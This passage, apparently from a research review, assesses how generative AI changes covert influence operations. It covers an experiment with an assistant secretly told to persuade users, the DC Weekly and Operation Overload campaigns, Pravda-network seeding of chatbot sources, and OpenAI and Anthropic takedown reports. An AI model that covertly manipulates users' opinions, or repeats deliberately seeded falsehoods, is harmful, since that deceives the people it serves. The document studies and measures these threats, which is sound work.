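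The secret instructions moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on payments of $1,500 a month. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of the group. The researchers then put suggested topics and an economic news story on the home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

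The rarity of persuasion attempts explains only part of the weak result. Among people whom the assistant tried to persuade, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People with the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade by giving people a lot of information, which is hard to do in passing while helping someone plan a budget.

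Participants in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but lose more users.

This experiment tested a restrained instruction on one low-profile issue, and participants knew that they were in a study. It also modeled a company that controls a chatbot, and few influence operations are in that position. A fake persona in a political discussion group would find far more openings, because people there are already talking about politics. Velez and colleagues note that the users who bring up politics with chatbots are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's opinions are the hardest to change.

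## Campaigns studied before and after they adopted AI

Outside the laboratory, operators have to find their own readers, keep platforms from removing their accounts and pay their staff. Researchers can learn what AI adds under those conditions by studying an operation that switches to AI partway through and using its earlier work as the baseline. They then don't have to guess what a similar team would have managed without AI.

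Comparing a campaign before and after it adopted AI comes closer than any other design to measuring uplift in the field. But if a war breaks out, a platform changes its rules or the operators get more money at about the time they adopt AI, the effects of that change look like effects of AI. Suitable cases are also rare, because operators don't announce when they start using a model.

### A fake newspaper for Washington

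The best-documented switch to AI happened at DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. It was meant to make invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, look like journalism. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story claiming that Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts. The operators surrounded these stories with ordinary news under the names of made-up journalists, so that anyone who followed a link would find what looked like a working newspaper.

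*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, examines what happened to that ordinary news. The researchers identified the site and copied its archive before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, so the operators were not yet responding to publicity. They analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

Before 20 September, every article could be traced word for word to a small group of other outlets, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had changed little except the name of the outlet. From that day on, searches for phrases from the articles found no matching text, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article from 20 September contained a line crediting OpenAI's GPT-3, followed by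 a disclaimer on behalf of Fox News.

Other stray lines showed that the operators had told the model to be cynical about NATO and the US government, and to favour Republicans over Democrats. They also had a model score news stories for importance, presumably to decide which ones to rewrite. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses the same sort of evidence, leaked prompts and repeated text, to show that language models produced another campaign's articles. Such slips will probably become rarer as models improve, which will make it harder to tell when later switches to AI happened.

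#### What changed

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before the switch | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mixture of topics within an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The last four rows compare June with October 2023. They give a language model's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article covered the subject.

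The site slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown. Comparing it with the slow months would have exaggerated the increase. Nobody knows why the site slowed down. The operators may have been rebuilding their system or short of staff, and output could have jumped once either problem was over.

Before it adopted AI, DC Weekly copied other people's articles instead of paying for writing. A simple program could have copied 2.4 times as many, so the increase didn't require a model. The model's more distinctive contribution was a wider choice of sources. Copied articles must already have the slant the operator wants, but a model can add that slant to a Fox News report or translate a Russian one. After the switch, DC Weekly took much of its material from Fox News and Russian state media.

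The entropy figures are weaker evidence of breadth. For each article, a statistical model estimated the share *pᵢ* of the text that belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated

**H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ**

An article entirely on one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 if the logarithms are natural. Because Wack and colleagues scored each article and then averaged the scores, the increase means individual articles mixed more topics. A site that ran one article on each of 28 subjects would still score 0.

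The war between Israel and Hamas could also have affected the results, because Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after DC Weekly switched to AI and news outlets of every kind changed what they covered. Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and found that coverage of guns and crime still rose, but they accept that something else inside the operation may have changed along with the software. Comparing DC Weekly with a similar propaganda site that did not adopt AI that autumn would help separate the effect of AI from other changes. If that site had grown 1.5-fold over the same months, AI could account for only about a 1.6-fold increase at DC Weekly.

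#### Persuasion held steady, and readership is unknown

For the survey, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 between the periods on a scale from 0 to 1, which could also be due to chance. People were no less willing to share the AI articles.

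Experienced partisan writers wrote the copied articles, so matching them is an impressive result for the model. The survey used only articles about Ukraine, which made the comparison fair but left out the new articles on guns and crime. Participants judged DC Weekly after reading an article, but the survey didn't test whether a full front page made an invented scoop more believable than a thin one did, which was the site's main purpose.

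Wack and colleagues had no readership figures for the site, so the formula from the first section has no value for reach per item. Because the number of items rose 2.4-fold and the persuasion effect stayed about the same, AI increased the total effect only if average readership per article stayed above 42 per cent of its earlier level.

### More sites, few readers

The operators continued after they were exposed, and within months several near-identical sites appeared that posed as newspapers from other American cities. The security company Recorded Future studied such sites under the name CopyCop. The operation set up more than 200 websites in 2025, according to *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). Some imitated media in the United States, France and Canada, while others posed as fact-checking organisations writing in Turkish,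 Ukrainian and Swahili.

An operator can more easily replace a site that journalists have exposed if a model can fill the new one with articles. A copying program could fill it too, but identical text would make it easy to link 200 sites to one another. A model can vary the text, but CopyCop did not take full advantage of this. Its sites often ran nearly the same headlines and sometimes published the prompt by mistake.

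Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations that used AI. They found that operators were producing more content, and faster, but its quality was low and real audiences were small. Common faults were bad grammar, garbled text in pictures, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still had the AI tool's watermark. Operators had mostly used AI to cut costs and had not raised their standards.

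Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's case with the largest numbers is Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and criticised the United States. By 2023 it had made more than 4,500 video essays with AI voices and had 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, or about 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount this audience because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. That is a reason for suspicion, but most people who watch a video never comment on it. The views could have been bought, or they could have come from real people who watched only part of a video. The gain in production is clearer, because thousands of videos would otherwise have needed human narrators.

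Covert posts also got little engagement before generative AI was widely used. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, describes six covert networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 US midterms, just before ChatGPT came out. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) got no likes. The low readership of AI-assisted posts is therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI writing, since most covert posts also failed when people wrote them. Spamouflage, a large pro-China operation that Graphika has tracked since 2019, first flooded platforms with identical videos. It later added AI presenters and profile pictures but was still easy to recognise as fake.

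Researchers can only review operations that somebody has caught, and clumsy ones are the easiest to catch. *Cheap Tricks* may therefore describe mainly the less skilled operations.

### Operation Overload

The most complete counts of output before and after heavy AI use come from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679. Its operators make fake videos, pictures and web pages with the logos of real news organisations, then email fact-checkers and journalists asking them to check whether the material is genuine. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company that worked with the non-profit Reset Tech, wrote in its first report on the campaign that the operators probably want to waste journalists' time and get the fakes into the news through articles that debunk them. CheckFirst had identified more than 800 organisations as targets by June 2024, according to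 Recorded Future (2024).

CheckFirst's third report on *Operation Overload* covers the period from September 2024. For that period, the researchers recorded nearly 600 fakes and over 700 emails, and found that the campaign had misused the names of more than 180 people and institutions. The table uses the exact counts from Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (2025), an account of that report first published by WIRED. The monthly rates assume periods of twelve and eight months.

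| | July 2023 – June 2024 | September 2024 – May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Different fakes found | 230 | 587 |
| Fakes per month | 19 | 73 |
| Videos among them | 150 | 367 |
| Videos as a share of all fakes | 65% | 63% |

Monthly output rose almost fourfold, and the researchers concluded that consumer AI tools, which anyone can use, had helped to make most of the later fakes. One video added a cloned voice to real footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. In the original footage she was talking about a research prize. Other fake pictures showed Muslim migrants setting fires in Berlin and Paris, and an image-analysis tool attributed them to the generator Flux with 99 per cent confidence.

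However, the campaign was already using some AI in the earlier period, so the comparison is between light and heavy use. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, it had promoted an AI-made film in which a fake Tom Cruise attacked the International Olympic Committee. The number of fakes found also depends on how hard people look for them, and by the later period CheckFirst had a year's practice at recognising the campaign's work. Better searching might explain some of the growth, though hardly all of it.

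#### Views, bots and removals

Gilbert reports that thirteen TikTok accounts collected 3 million views before the platform restricted them. On X, a video that falsely claimed the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine passed 4 million views, according to *Stolen voices* by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. But almost everything else in the ISD sample depended on bots for its likes and shares.

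ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) examined about 300 accounts from the second quarter of 2025 and found no notable response from real users. Some TikTok posts had more likes than views, a usual sign of fake engagement. On X, one group of bots would share a post within the same minute. On Bluesky, where ISD found no bots, posts averaged less than one like. Millions of views may not have cost much. At the price the NATO centre in Riga paid on X in 2025, 3 million views would cost under €200, although prices on TikTok may differ.

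Removals also cancelled some of the growth. X had taken down 20 per cent of the posts ISD sampled in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 per cent of those in the second. To keep the same number of posts online, the operators would have had to publish about three times as many. ISD suggests that platforms were investigating more, or that the campaign had become so predictable that automatic filters recognised it. If the filters were responding to the bots and the number of posts, higher output made removal more likely.

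The campaign also did not become steadily more sophisticated. In the second quarter, 96 per cent of its posts on X were in English, up from 69 per cent. The share impersonating individuals, such as academics and journalists, fell by 30 points to 7 per cent, while the share impersonating media organisations rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The operators shifted from cloning particular people towards using stolen logos, a method far older than generative AI, though they still added AI voiceovers.

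AI may have helped most with the campaign's other aim of wasting fact-checkers' time, which doesn't require a public audience. Each plausible fake can take a fact-checker an hour, so four times as many fakes could waste four times as many hours. The researchers told WIRED that the emails themselves were not AI-written. They estimated that the operators had sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients, which is roughly the total if every recipient got each of the 700 recorded emails. Newsrooms can limit the damage by ignoring the emails, and ISD now advises reporting on the campaign only when a fake attracts a real audience or the tactics change.

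### Fewer posts on X

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American technology company Two Six Technologies, describes nearly the opposite development. The company trained machine-learning models to find covert pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X and compared the accounts' behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It included only accounts that posted openly pro-Russia or pro-China material, hid any official connection, and either used automation or pretended to be someone else.

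These accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Their original posts did not get longer, and the number of active accounts stayed between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled on the pro-Russia side and doubled on the pro-China side. Pro-Russia accounts used a median of six languages, up from two. They also posted more slowly, and more of them went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Two Six concludes that operators are using AI to improve and translate their content rather than to publish more.

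The models' average precision was 86 per cent, so about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged were wrongly flagged. Their recall was 83 per cent, so they missed about 17 of every 100 accounts they should have flagged. These errors are too small to explain a fall by half unless the error rates changed over time. They may well have, because accounts that behave more like people are harder for a model to flag, so some of the most active accounts could have dropped out of the count.

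Two Six also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its expertise, and its blog post on the findings invites readers to request the full report. Customers need such a company more if operators are becoming subtler. For most of what it describes, Two Six didn't observe the accounts using AI, and it inferred that they "probably" used AI for translation from the number of languages. Its data also don't cover a period before generative AI, since they begin more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

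The fall in posts may be a poor measure of how much new material the operators write. In 2026 only 10 per cent of the accounts' posts contained original content, and the rest were reposts. If the share was 5 per cent in 2024, for instance, the amount of original material stayed the same while total posting halved. Language models don't help with reposting, so a fall in reposts is not evidence of how AI affects writing.

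### Whether the findings conflict

DC Weekly's operators controlled their own website, where they could publish as much as they liked and extra articles made the site look more genuine. On X, a high posting rate is one sign of a fake account. An operator who saves time with AI therefore has good reason to use it to publish more articles on a website, but to disguise accounts better on X. For *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 working paper with the same title as the DC Weekly study, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people who make or fight propaganda in India and Taiwan. They too found that AI helped operators work across languages and avoid detection.

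Two Six also left out throwaway accounts that push a single story, and it did not cover Telegram, where Overload shares its material through more than 600 channels. Its figures would therefore miss much of what CheckFirst counted. None of the studies followed one operator on both its own websites and X, so they did not test whether the kind of platform explains the difference.

Timing may also explain some of it. Graphika's cases date from 2025 or earlier, and X began removing far more Overload posts in the spring of 2025. Operators who saw this happen might have cut back. Their aims changed too. By Two Six's count, positive messages about the United States or Americans, especially Trump, fell by 82 per cent between 2025 and 2026, after Moscow had lost hope that he would force Ukraine to accept its terms. Operators may also have needed more posts in an election year than in 2026. Budgets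 matter too, because an operator who gets more money can buy AI tools and hire more people at the same time, and outsiders would see only the rise in output.

A campaign's output may also depend on which models its operators can use. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts based on harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. Claude Haiku 4.5 relayed the claim in 9 per cent of its responses and Ministral 14B in 91 per cent. An operator who loses access to one model can switch to a more compliant one, so a campaign's output may change after adoption for reasons unrelated to the technology's abilities.

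The results agree on audience engagement. The typical account in the Two Six data got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, no better than the networks of 2022. Each year about 15 pro-Russia accounts did have tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, many from real people. They were also the accounts that wrote most of their own material, with original content in 72 per cent of their posts. If AI writing makes an operation on X more effective, it probably does so through a handful of accounts like these.

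### Comparing 2016 with 2024

Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, tried to compare influence operations before and after generative AI across two US presidential elections. They took 1,063 tweets by Russian trolls from the day of a presidential debate in 2016, and 132,923 election tweets from the same seven hours on a debate day in 2024. Retweets fell from 40 per cent of posts to almost none. Posts on the same subject also became much less alike, by a measure called the Jaccard score:

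**J(A, B) = words found in both posts ÷ words found in either**

The average score fell from 0.99, which means nearly identical wording, to 0.27. Cho and Yoon consider this consistent with operators using AI to write the same message in many ways, but say they have not shown that AI caused the change.

The evidence doesn't support even that much. The 2016 tweets came from a known operation, but the 2024 tweets are a general collection about the election, probably written mostly by ordinary people and news outlets. The paper's example of varied wording is a set of posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which was real news that thousands of people would have described in their own words. The high score for 2016 came largely from retweets, which repeat the original. People on X retweet often, so the 2024 collection, with only 0.01 per cent retweets, was probably gathered in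 a way that left them out. A useful comparison would need accounts that researchers had tied to the same operator in both years.

### Publishing for chatbots

Some operators may not need human readers. The Pravda network, run from Moscow, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, on about 150 websites, according to Quelle and colleagues. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The operators copy their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

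Copying and ordinary machine translation would therefore be enough to explain the volume without generative AI. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimates that Russian networks produce at least 3 million AI-generated articles a year, which is compatible with copying if the group counts AI translations as AI-generated. Either way, generative AI adds a new audience here, the chatbots. Researchers call deliberately publishing for them LLM (large language model) grooming.

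In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi, one of the two people who ran the audit, later said the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard concluded the network was targeting AI models, not human readers.

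*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) reached a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Britain and from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

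| Questions about | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five very specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that looks up an obscure claim about a laboratory in Armenia may find only the Pravda version. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it.

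Another detail in their results counts against grooming. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. Gemini could still have picked up the claims in training without citing anything.

Grooming and data voids overlap more than the study's title suggests. An operator who publishes thousands of articles on a neglected subject is exploiting a data void, and the researchers mention that people can create one on purpose. Lawfare takes a middle position, attributing some chatbot errors to false stories that have spread widely on their own and others to deliberate seeding. The operator's intention makes no difference to someone who asks about the Armenian laboratory. The number of people who ask such questions matters more, but neither audit measured it. Both audits tested models from early 2025, but Google's and Microsoft's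 tools repeated the Talarico story in October 2026, which suggests that newer models still have the problem.

Both audits tested chatbots' answers and could not separate what a model had learned in training from what it had just found on the web. Evidence on training comes from a 2026 *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues, cited by Quelle and colleagues, in which language models rated governments more favourably when asked in the national language of a country with tight media control. That bias comes from the everyday output of whole national media systems, which makes up much of the text available in those languages. Pravda's 3.6 million articles are a far smaller share of English text, so the network is more likely to influence answers in smaller languages or on subjects that few others write about.

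## What takedown reports show

The studies of DC Weekly and Operation Overload relied on material that the operators had published. AI companies and social media platforms can see more because operators do part of their work on those companies' services. When a company removes an operation, it sometimes publishes a takedown report describing what it found. These reports are the best evidence of what operators ask AI models to do. They are weaker evidence of uplift, since a log of prompts doesn't show what the same people would have done without a model.

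### What each company can see

An AI company sees the instructions that operators type and the answers they get. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who even had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which set out how they planned to keep fake Facebook accounts active. But the company can't see what happens to the material once an operator copies it out of the chat window. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company may find an operation while people are still building it, and then has to rely on public posts, other companies' data and press reports to learn what became of it.

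A social media platform can see which accounts posted, who followed them and how many real users responded, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the text. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta both acted against Stoic, an Israeli firm. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, OpenAI found Stoic's operation had used OpenAI's models to write articles, comments and biographies for invented people. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

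Operators also use models from several AI companies. In October 2025, OpenAI linked an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor OpenAI had caught in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's model, doesn't make images, so an operator in Bangladesh had it write 1,500 descriptions of pictures, then presumably pasted them into another company's image generator. The companies share leads to fill some of the gaps this leaves. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya, and a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led it to one in the Central African Republic.

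### How the Breakout Scale works

Most takedown reports by AI companies use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. To see how its six categories differ, suppose that operators forge a letter from a government ministry:

1. The letter stays on one platform, among the users the operators first showed it to.
2. It spreads to other groups on that platform, or the operators post it on several platforms and nobody else takes it up.
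3. Real users spread it on several platforms.
4. News outlets outside social media report it.
5. A celebrity or another very prominent person repeats it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

An operation's most successful item determines its category. If a newspaper prints one forged letter, the whole operation is in Category Four, even if a thousand other letters failed. Audience size matters less than who passes the item on. An operation with four million bought views would stay in Category Two, while an article with 300 readers in a small but genuine newspaper could raise it to Category Four.

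The scale therefore works well for distinguishing real spread from bought popularity. But its categories can't be used as values for reach in the formula from the first section, and the scale doesn't measure persuasion.

Nimmo is now principal investigator at OpenAI, so the scale's inventor and his colleagues assign the company's ratings. That should keep the ratings consistent over time, though an outsider might rate a borderline case differently.

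### OpenAI's reports up to August 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. The company found no significant increase in the operations' audiences due to its services. All the operations mixed AI material with human work. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, the main challenge.

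The later reports describe more kinds of use but little more success. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations, about one a month. One of them, Stop News, combined political material with advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling, so OpenAI suspected that a commercial firm was running covert campaigns for hire. Several cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) relied on outlets that the operators or their allies already had. In the case OpenAI called No Bell, a probably Russian user generated long articles on African politics, and Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola carried some of the material, according to United24 Media's *Russia runs ChatGPT-powered propaganda farms to target Africa*. In another, Fish Food, users wrote posts in Russian, English and Spanish for Rybar,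 an established pro-Russian network, according to United24 Media's *OpenAI disrupts Russia-linked ChatGPT misuse*. Rybar already had an audience, so it probably gained mainly from the extra languages.

The table gives a selection of OpenAI's cases, including the two from October 2026.

| Operation and report date | Who ran it | What AI did | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic, May 2024 | Israeli firm | Articles, comments, invented people | No significant gain from AI | 2 or lower |
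| VAGue Focus, June 2025 | Probably based in China | Helped to run an invented news brand | Little sign that real people shared it | Low 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 | Probably a Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | Comments and comic strips | No meaningful spread | 2 |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | Probably based in China, with signs of links to the police | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response | 1 |
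| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Very probably based in Russia | Promotional posts | Few views per post | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026: comments | Based in Iran, possibly a firm for hire | Batches of comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026: articles | The same | Edited articles and emails to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
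| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Based in Russia | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | Press stories, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

Follower numbers can mislead in such cases. One VAGue Focus account on X had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then went silent for a decade. OpenAI thought the operators had probably taken over an abandoned account.

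#### Data centres and tariffs

In the Data Center Bandwagon campaign, operators posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X next to links to genuine local news stories about power prices, which were the campaign's most credible material. Many Americans were already worried about their electricity bills. In the Tech and Tariffs campaign, operators asked for cartoons that criticised American trade policy, and specified that only President Trump should appear and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts.

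A related group of accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, allows a rough comparison because none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. They failed as completely as the accounts that had. OpenAI found no prominent real user who had repeated the claim and no sign that it had spread beyond X. The operators may have used another company's model, so this doesn't cleanly compare AI writing with human writing, but whether AI or people wrote the posts evidently wasn't what limited these campaigns.

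#### A think tank made of copied articles

The Russian operators of the International Burke Institute put copied articles on its website, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operation's Telegram channels, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, drew larger audiences than the institute's own accounts.

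The operators were careful to have ChatGPT hide their Russian origins in posts, yet one article on the website called a German government the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition. A current language model would almost certainly have avoided the mistake, so the operators apparently didn't use ChatGPT there, although it could have improved the website. They may have preferred to copy articles because real scholars' work already looks scholarly.

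The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the website was still publishing after OpenAI banned the accounts and still listed UNICEF as a partner, although UNICEF denied being one. Losing ChatGPT evidently didn't stop the operation, but its operators could have switched to another model.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described the first operations that the company had rated above 3. OpenAI rated Dark Clark, which targeted Latin America, a 5.

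Dark Clark's operators worked from Russia, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Posing as an invented person, Mia Clark, they hired and paid local researchers and set their tasks. The researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

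Several hoaxes drew a public response. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from a fake regional education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles despise. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the government denied this.

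The politician's reaction and the official denials presumably explain the high rating. The research centre may have contributed little to it, because the press stories, fact-checks and denials were about the hoaxes.

In the Bogus Bylines operation, operators in Iran pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the emails to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

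#### What would have happened without AI

OpenAI judged that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. One way to test this for Dark Clark is to ask how the same team could have done each of its main tasks without a model.

| Task | AI's known part | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to superiors | Wrote many of them | An employee who writes Russian |
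| Articles for the research centre | Apparently small, as local staff did most of the research | The same staff |
| Email to schools in Lima | Unclear | A false address and a Spanish speaker |
| "Leaked" documents | Helped to create them | A forger with editing software |
| Fake audio | Wrote scripts | A scriptwriter and a voice actor |

A team that could pay salaried researchers abroad could also have used any of the older methods, even for the audio. Faking a famous voice used to require a skilled imitator, but any Bolivian actor could have played the water company employee, because hardly anyone in Bolivia would have known the employee's voice. Few Ecuadorians would have recognised the consul's voice either.

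AI probably helped most with language. A team in Russia had to instruct staff in several Latin American countries without giving itself away, and awkward Spanish from "Mia Clark" might have made a researcher suspicious. A bilingual employee could have written those messages, but the team would have had to find one and trust them to keep quiet.

The time saved in Bogus Bylines is easier to estimate. If a fluent freelance writer needs two days to write and pitch an article, a hundred articles would take 200 working days, or about 60 per cent of one person's time over the 15 months. The true figure is lower because the total of nearly 100 includes articles that outlets republished from one another. So a funded operator could have got the same output by hiring one good writer. But without ChatGPT, an operator who had no access to a fluent writer might not have been able to get the articles accepted.

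AI may also have delayed the exposure of these bylines, because original text avoids the plagiarism that gave away the Inside Syria Media Center's invented journalists. But using ChatGPT let OpenAI see the operators' prompts, and all seven names are now useless to the operators. A hosted model can increase both an operation's output and its risk of exposure.

In Bogus Bylines, the same operators used the same model for articles and for batches of social media comments. The articles reached Category Four and the comments Category Two, so the difference came from the method, not from access to AI. Editors chose to publish the articles, and readers already trusted the outlet. OpenAI likewise found across its 30 cases that operations placing material in real media tend to spread further than those relying on fake accounts.

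#### Whether operations are getting more successful

The two high ratings in one month, after more than two years of low ones, may reflect slow discovery as much as growing success. The first Bogus Bylines article appeared in July 2025, so the operation was already publishing while OpenAI issued reports that described mostly Category One and Two campaigns. OpenAI may have needed a long time to find a careful operation.

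Both operations also look like the work of experienced people. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for stunts that investigators had tied to Politology, a Russian network with roots in the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also financed the Internet Research Agency. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI could not establish that Politology ran Dark Clark. If it did, the operators had been planting stories and hiring unwitting locals since long before ChatGPT, and were already skilled at deception without it.

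The operators' internal reports are poor evidence of success because in some of them the operators claimed credit for events unrelated to the operation. OpenAI therefore based its rating on published stories. ChatGPT may have helped these operators mainly to impress their superiors.

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale.

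| Operation | What Claude did | Where the material went | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio station, Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts | Iranian messaging services and other platforms | 3 |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | 300 false stories, 1,500 headlines | YouTube, Facebook and TikTok | 3 |
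| Operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | Reports, United Nations testimony, files on politicians | About 300 fake accounts and a front organisation | 3 |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts | 2 |
| Turkish technology firm, targeting Malaysia | Software to profile voters and run fake accounts | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
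| Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group | Live chats under a real activist's name | Telegram and the group's own media | 2 |
| Lone operator in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | X | 1 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions, scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated |

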